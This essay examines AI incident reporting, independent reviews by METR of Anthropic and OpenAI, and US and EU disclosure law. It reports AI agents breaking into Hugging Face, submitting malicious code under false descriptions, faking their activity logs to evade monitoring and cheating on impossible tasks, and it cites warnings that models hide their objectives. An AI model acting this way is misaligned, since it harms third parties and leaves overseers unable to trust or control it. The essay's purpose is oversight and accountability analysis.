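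A recommendation can depend on facts that the investigators don't have, as in the case of the room-booking agent. Suppose each of its roughly 7,500 unauthorised logins a year costs $40 in staff time. A licensing law that halved the number of logins would save about $150,000 a year, so it wouldn't be worth it on these grounds if it cost $2 million a year.

Suppose also that 1 login in 10,000 exposes the payroll and leads to a loss of $5 million. The expected loss from payroll theft is then $3.75 million a year. Halving it saves another $1.875 million, which brings the total saving to just over $2 million, so the law barely pays for itself. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the total saving is less than $340,000. The company's 400 runs provide almost no evidence about which probability is right.

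People who find a danger have a duty to report it clearly, say how serious they think it is and recommend any urgent protective steps. They may also have useful views on wider policy, but they don't need to include them in the findings. If their policy advice depends on evidence the public can't see, they should try to get that evidence released, or at least checked by an independent body, so that readers don't have to accept the advice on trust.

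### When a recommendation leaves the record intact

A separate document is usually the best choice when the advice goes beyond fixing the problem in the report. For narrow technical fixes, a labelled section at the end is enough. Either can work if the author meets these conditions:

- The factual account is complete without the recommendation, and comes out no later than the recommendation does.
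- The author includes facts that support other remedies, even cheaper or less dramatic ones.
- The recommendation names the findings it relies on and lists the further assumptions it needs about costs, future capabilities and people's values.
- Readers can see who is making the recommendation and what that person or organisation stands to gain.
- The people who would have to act on it can reply, and the author publishes or links to the reply.

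Authors can test the first two conditions by replacing the recommendation with its opposite. The room-booking company might replace "Governments should license companies that build such agents" with "Ordinary office security is enough". If the company would then want to change the count of logins, the order of events or the description of the agent's behaviour, its policy position has already affected the record.

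## Outside review and the terms it is done on

An outside reviewer can check a developer's claims against records the public never sees. If the room-booking company lets a reviewer read the logs of all 400 runs, she can confirm that the agent logged in to the live calendar three times, and she might find a fourth login the company missed. If she gets only the logs of those three runs, she can confirm the three logins but could not find a fourth. In both cases, the company could truthfully write that an independent expert had reviewed its findings.

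Even a reviewer with every log can't examine what nobody recorded. If a test was poor, she can say so, but she can't draw a reliable conclusion from its results. The company can also usually ignore her advice. The value of her review depends mostly on what she and the company agree before she starts.

### What the terms decide

| Term | How it could weaken a review of the room-booking agent |
|---|---|
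| Scope | The company asks what the agent did, but not why its own staff overlooked the first login |
| Records and staff | The company chooses which logs to hand over and which employees may talk |
| Time | The reviewer has two days and reads 30 of the 400 runs |
| Payment | She hopes that the company will hire her again |
| Redaction | The company cuts the passage on how the agent found the password and calls it a trade secret |
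| Veto | The company blocks the whole review |
| Right to report what is missing | She may publish her conclusion, but may not mention that the company cut the evidence for it |

A veto does less damage if people already know that a review is under way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is dangerous. A reviewer would write a favourable report on 40% of dangerous agents and 80% of safe ones, and the company vetoes every unfavourable report. If the company announces a review and no report appears, the reader can infer that it was unfavourable. An unfavourable report is three times as likely for a dangerous agent as for a safe one (60% against 20%), so the reader's estimate should rise to 43%. If companies never announce reviews and only 30% of them commission one, the lack of a report should raise the estimate only to 22%.

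Reviewers can help readers by describing their own terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard form for this after surveying 25 papers and interviewing 10 experts. They want reviewers to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout, and to cover six subjects:

- *Who*: the reviewers' expertise, track record and possible biases
- *What*: the system, the purpose of the review, and the changes that would make its findings out of date
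- *How*: the methods, and how to read the scores
- *Access and resources*: what the reviewers could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had
- *Integrity*: how the developer chose the reviewers, and who paid them
- *Review and communication*: any independent check of the methods, a plain summary, and a way to report errors

In their main description of these subjects, Staufer and colleagues don't mention whether the developer could edit or veto the text. A reviewer who uses the form should add that information.

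They also scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, from 0 to 2 on each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Three of those 17 were by METR and also scored 0 for integrity. Some of the others were developers' papers about their own models, which might not seem to need such a statement. METR's reviews since then have been much more open about their terms.

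### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In its 2026 reviews, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had clearly explained the evidence for its main claims, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claims. This let METR agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. The table gives three ratings from the updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, all for the section on automated research.

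| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |

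METR rated the information "sufficient" only because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer in its 16-person staff survey. METR recommended that people read the original review instead, because it covers what Anthropic had published.

The ratings overlap, because METR called a fault "critical" only if it was bad enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR already had other reasons to think the risk was very low, so even very serious faults in Anthropic's argument could hardly have been rated critical. METR said that without this outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and might have rated some faults critical. A reader who sees only "significant issues" could therefore overestimate how well Anthropic's own evidence supported the conclusion. Adding a fourth rating for how well the report's own evidence supports its conclusion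 would prevent this.

METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though it redacted nothing, and METR could disclose whether any redactions had been made. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, but METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed a veto. METR wanted future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of its evidence out of the public report.

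METR had examined that kind of decision in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it judged Anthropic's redactions by the same four criteria as in its 2025 review of the pilot report:

- what kind of text Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons were good
- whether Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
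- whether any removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed. It found that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Outsiders could not have established any of this from the public version.

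Knowing the earlier report also helped METR review the 2026 one. In 2025, Anthropic had listed several conditions for its conclusion, including that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, since a model could also sabotage research at such a developer. The 2026 report omitted this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

Anthropic revised its 2026 sabotage report after reading a draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR dropped or downgraded others after Anthropic answered its questions privately, and readers have to take those answers on trust. But METR also published some facts it had learned privately, including that Anthropic's scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's basic human check of those tasks found nothing more worrying than in the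 rest.

METR's own mistake in that review shows how much a reviewer depends on the records. In March, METR wrote that all five employees Anthropic had contacted about the staff survey had changed their answers. It learned of the missing answer only later, from correspondence with Anthropic.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was much more ambitious. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, describe its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

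OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The extra time let the investigators correct at least one serious misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word in many of the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If they had written their report after two days, they might have missed the main coordinator.

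The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. On the first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each had been sent from. They concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check whether a company has handed over only the flattering records, though it still relied on OpenAI's copy of the messages.

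Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught that error but expected that they had missed others, and they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They thought they couldn't have done the job in the time they had without AI. Using a model from another company would at least have avoided relying on one that had powered some of the attacking agents.

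OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' unauthorised message boards in May and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question could help OpenAI by shifting attention from its model to the test, but it was also sensible. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

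Three of METR's published questions did not make the list:

- Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it?

OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, so their work doesn't confirm that report.

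OpenAI couldn't remove the description of the investigation's scope and terms. It could redact any other nonpublic information, which covered nearly everything the investigators had found. It seems to have used this power sparingly. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the model, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it.

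The investigators' hopes of future access also influenced the report, though less visibly. In addition to its redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed in a footnote that they had been "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. The disclosure is to their credit, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

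Critics complained more about OpenAI than about the investigators. One argued that the company had got the publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny of a real one, and that readers could deny the company that benefit by not believing it. The critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, and suggested that the law should require such investigations after serious incidents if companies won't accept them voluntarily.

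Wijk and colleagues had already argued that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and that the exercise had set an excellent precedent. The results support the first claim, because without the visits the public would have had only OpenAI's word about what hundreds of agents had written to one another. The critics' complaint is stronger on the precedent, because other companies could copy the narrow scope as easily as the openness about it. Limited access is better than no access for the seven questions the investigators examined, but it could be worse for the excluded questions if people assume that someone independent has checked those too.

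### More access, more redaction

METR got far more access at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 but could publish much less of what it saw. Over about 11 weeks, its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase.

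METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

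According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported seeing no evidence of a significant obstacle to further progress. This is one of METR's most alarming findings, because an obstacle might slow the acceleration. But thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so an expert who suspects that METR overlooked one can't check.

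Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, since any reader could use details that speed up AI research. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text contains such details and how much is only commercially sensitive. METR could have published its view on this, as it did for the five sabotage passages, and Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to a second reviewer.

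Anthropic's reviewers have also had much less access than this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

| METR's work, by date of publication | What the reviewers could use | The company's power over the text | What the company held back |
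|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and private answers | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor point |
| Anthropic on automated research, May | Supplementary document and private answers | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers | Redaction | Some details, which the investigators marked |
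| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Faster research at Anthropic, November | Wide internal data and staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A lack of redactions is therefore a weak sign of openness, since a company has little reason to redact a review by people who have seen few of its secrets. The public probably learned more from the heavily redacted November assessment than from the unredacted October review, because METR had seen much more and could disclose that evidence was missing.

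Wide access also let METR challenge Anthropic on a point with practical consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR used another arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a METR thread reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then approve or refuse the disclosure of its non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the public report. This protects secrets without letting a company soften the wording, though a company can still withhold facts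 that would make the report's claims convincing.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work and is funded by donations. But it accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them, which it needs to do the work. Refusing fees removes only one reason to please developers, since METR still depends on them for future access.

### The incident investigation and the embedded evaluators

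The November assessment is separate from the investigation of Anthropic's own break-ins that METR agreed to in September, as the Indian Express noted. The investigation was to last an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. If those weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November, a day before the assessment came out.

The announced terms of METR's review at Anthropic were broader than those at OpenAI, because Anthropic promised transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let METR look for a broader pattern. When the findings are published, readers should check whether METR could report on everything it was allowed to see.

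McCandlish also distinguished the November assessment, which had begun much earlier, from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September. Jurkovic and colleagues started their October review before Anthropic published "An update on independent evaluators" and didn't have the access it describes, though they expected different terms in future. So neither the assessment nor the review shows how embedded evaluators work in practice.

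Permanent evaluators would have time to notice things a six-day review would miss, such as a warning that staff ignored in May. They would also see more secrets than a short-term reviewer. If Anthropic kept the redaction rights it had in November, it could cut most of what they learned before anyone else read it. Evaluators should therefore at least have the right to disclose that important evidence is missing, as METR did then. Preferably, a second reader outside the company would also see the full version.

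Who can ask for a review also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August Risk Report but had not used it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation. A reviewer appointed by the trust would still have needed that cooperation to see the records, but would have had less reason to please the company's managers.

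## What the law says about statements that are true but misleading

In law, a *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it. Several laws treat half-truths much like lies, but they are much weaker against a company that says nothing. This difference matters in AI because developers can lawfully withhold a great deal of information.

### Statements to investors

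The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote and enforces. Part (b) applies to statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares. It bans untrue statements of material facts and the omission of a material fact if "the statements made" would mislead people without it. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

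The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) on the words "statements made". Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a UN body adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss this in its offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie for leaving out the limit, because another SEC rule requires companies to disclose such trends.

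The justices unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not *pure omissions*, in which a company says nothing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who tells them he had dessert. Breaking a separate duty to disclose doesn't turn silence into a half-truth, although the SEC can still punish the company for breaking that duty.

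Suppose the room-booking company has investors. If it publishes nothing about security, they can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over its failure to mention the three logins to the live calendar. If it writes "We test our agent for unauthorised access before every release", the statement is true, but leaving out the three logins could make it misleading. A company that publishes a lot about safety therefore takes on more legal risk than a rival that publishes nothing.

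The legal risk is limited because a plaintiff must show that the company meant to mislead or, in most courts, was reckless. The omitted fact must also be material. In July 2026, OpenAI misleadingly wrote that its security team had found its agents' activity "internally". But the same post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, so the dates OpenAI left out probably wouldn't have changed what investors thought OpenAI was worth.

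Courts have applied the rule to press releases and other public statements that investors could be expected to rely on, so it can apply to a safety post. It also covers shares in private companies, and developers sell shares long before listing on a stock exchange.

The law is stricter about a *registration statement*, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if it omits a material fact that the law required it to contain, even if the omission doesn't make any statement misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

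In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe the risk from our models is low" could therefore be a half-truth if the company had never tested them. The Court also held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong.

### Anthropic's prospectus

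Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, called an S-1, on 1 June, and the public version came out on 26 October. It therefore published its July account of its security incidents and the September revision while preparing to sell shares. Investors could later cite both, though the timing doesn't show that the sale affected the wording of either.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the 335-page filing warns that models could resist being shut down and use blackmail to keep running. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a more specific warning that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic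 also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one has almost no downside, so companies list remote risks as well as likely ones. The word "could" can describe a 25% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, and such a list shouldn't be read as a confession or a forecast. Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company planning to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing understated the danger quite a lot, because it mentions threats to humanity's existence only briefly. Both can be right, since they used different baselines. The filing is alarming compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with the 10% to 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of AI destroying humanity.

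Saying that something "could" happen may mislead if it has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for saying its users' data could be misused when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake with its break-ins, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results.

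A prospectus can also help readers check the company's safety documents. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. That is compatible with the October warning, because a risk can be low now while becoming harder to measure. But the rating depends on the measurements, so anyone who repeats the rating should include the warning.

### Statements to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

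The FTC also distinguishes half-truths from silence, but it can still act against some silence. International Harvester had not properly warned owners that its tractors could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the tank. In 1984, the FTC decided that this silence was unfair, though not deceptive, because it caused serious injuries that owners couldn't reasonably have avoided. A developer that hid a dangerous fault in an AI agent could face the same argument.

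On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The inquiry does not establish that any of them deceived customers.

### California's ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers fewer subjects than the FTC's ban, but it applies even when no purchase is involved. Under the law, the developer of a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules.

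A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The ban therefore would not cover a misleading sentence about stray calendar bookings.

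The law excuses an honest mistake only if the statement was also reasonable in the situation. An honest writer who never looked at the test results could still break the law. A California Legislature analysis lists this exception among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

If a developer redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

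| Law | Does silence count? | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | No | Yes, unless it was reckless | Investors and the SEC |
| Section 11 | Yes, if the law required the fact | No | Buyers of the shares |
| FTC's ban on deception | Rarely, but silence can be unfair | No | The FTC |
| SB 53's ban | No, but a separate duty requires some publication | Only if the statement was also reasonable | California's attorney general |

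### One sentence under three laws

Suppose a large developer announces a new model with the sentence "In our final tests, the model gave no useful help with making a biological weapon in any of 50 attempts." The sentence is true, but the testers had the safety filters on. A week earlier, with the filters off, the model gave useful help in 12 of 50 attempts, and the announcement doesn't mention this.

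The company made a statement, so this isn't a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b). Many investors would read the sentence as describing what the model can do, and the earlier result contradicts that reading. The earlier result is probably also material, since a model that can help make weapons could lead to lawsuits or new restrictions on sales. The company's state of mind would be the hardest part to prove, though an email in which a manager asked staff to leave out the earlier result would help a great deal.

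The FTC would have a weaker case. Customers get the model with its filters on, so the sentence describes their product fairly well. Someone who wants help with spreadsheets is also unlikely to choose a model because of that sentence. The case would be stronger if the company had used the sentence to advertise the model to schools and knew that students could easily switch the filters off.

SB 53 fits best because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, and the attorney general wouldn't need to find an investor or customer who had relied on the sentence. The company could argue that its writer had seen only the final tests. That might show good faith, but it would be hard to call the statement reasonable if the earlier results were in the same folder.

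Adding this sentence would remove most of the problem under all three: "With its safety filters off, the model gave useful help in 12 of 50 attempts."

The company couldn't solve the problem by cutting the original sentence and saying nothing about biological weapons. Rule 10b-5(b) would no longer apply, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model.

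### What developers must report

A ban on misleading statements can't reveal an incident that nobody mentions, so lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have required developers to report some incidents to the authorities.

| Law | What is reportable | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
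| New York's RAISE Act | The same | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

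SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

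New York's legislators first wanted to define safety incidents by a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They later adopted California's definition instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories promise to report within five days. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty to report, normally to national authorities. Under the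 EU's 2026 amendments, some report directly to the AI Office by the same deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

All these laws depend heavily on harm that has already happened. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), California's deception clause is the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU Act that does not require confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for fundamental rights. A developer might see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the weights, but never learn that the incident had become reportable, because the harm would occur outside its systems.

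The public may learn nothing from even a mandatory report. In California, a report has to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

In California, the attack could qualify only under the deception clause, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk materialized. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the clause in July, before much was known. They thought OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, but there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the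 hardest part to satisfy, since the attack did little financial damage.

On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, and neither matches the text of the law. The article said developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception clause. It also said the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception.

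New evidence emerged after the official spoke. Citing METR's investigation, published on 26 August, Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so the main remaining question is whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena's doubt is reasonable, but the clause requires evidence of risk, not damage. When hundreds of agents evade control and attack a company together, that is some evidence that a later attack could be much worse. A careful official could have decided either way by September. The office did not announce a different view, and told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

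New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so it couldn't have applied. Illinois's definition raises the same questions as California's.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI. It may not have had to under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, unless the damage to Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property. But OpenAI has signed the voluntary code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in on this scale looks like one. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation after such a report, or require developers to share lessons with one another.

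### The price of a candid report

As Hoefer pointed out, a candid report also helps people who want to sue or prosecute the company. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of negligence, but many admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong.

This can discourage reporting. Suppose, for example, that a developer has to report an incident and expects a $20 million lawsuit over it. The plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning without a candid report and a 30% chance with one, so reporting candidly adds $4 million to the developer's expected losses (20% of $20 million). If the penalty for not reporting is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, silence is $3 million cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. In practice, the choice is less simple because a jury may punish a company that hid an incident and customers may leave it. But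 lawmakers could remove the financial incentive to stay silent by raising the penalty above $4 million or by keeping the report out of the lawsuit.

Aviation law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the cause of a crash out of damages suits. It also protects people who report their own mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. European rules require aviation staff to report certain events, but also provide for non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites these rules as proof that a duty to report is compatible with protection for the reporter.

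GovAI proposed something similar for AI in September 2026. It recommended "piloting safe harbor arrangements", meaning trials in which companies that report early and candidly get some legal protection. Its other proposals would make the reports more useful. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what failed, and accept independent investigations of the most serious cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

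Reports of near misses are the easiest to justify protecting, because there is usually no victim who needs them as evidence. The case against protection is much stronger after real harm. A company like Hugging Face can't easily find out what went wrong inside OpenAI, so if a rule kept OpenAI's account out of court, Hugging Face could be left with no way to recover its losses. Fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. If an early report brought immunity, a careless company could report every incident without fixing the causes.

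The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks. The safety board is independent of the airlines, whereas AI developers mostly investigate themselves. Unless someone checked, a developer would get the same protection for a selective account of its own failure as for a complete one. And the NASA system protects pilots from penalties but doesn't excuse airlines from paying damages.

Companies disclosed many incidents in 2026 without legal protection, which suggests they don't always need it. But OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody knows how many incidents companies did not disclose, so a trial makes more sense than a permanent law.

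The safest form of legal protection would cover a company's report but not the facts in it. Plaintiffs couldn't quote the company's analysis of its own mistakes, but they could still demand the logs and emails and question the engineers. The protection would lapse if the report was late, left out something important, or described deliberate or reckless conduct. Chris Parker, a business professor interviewed by Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, drew a similar lesson from product recalls. He said companies need a reason to disclose defects that nobody else can see, and real consequences if they don't act.

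Lawmakers also have to avoid punishing companies for looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses its risks, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the ones that find the most problems don't suffer for it.

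Protecting employees is less controversial than protecting companies. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, so an outside tester who found that a developer had hidden a result would have less protection than an employee who found the same thing.

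## Checking a report as a reader

An outsider can answer these nine questions from public documents. They work best on one claim at a time, starting with the one the reader is most likely to repeat.

1. What did the author count, and out of how many?
2. Who chose what to include, and who did the scoring?
3. Which sentences are interpretations?
4. What does the author want?
5. Which result would have embarrassed the author, and does it appear?
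6. Do the headline, summary and captions match the tables and footnotes?
7. What does a second source say, and does it have evidence of its own?
8. What changed in later versions or statements?
9. Would the recommendation still stand if the figures were wrong?

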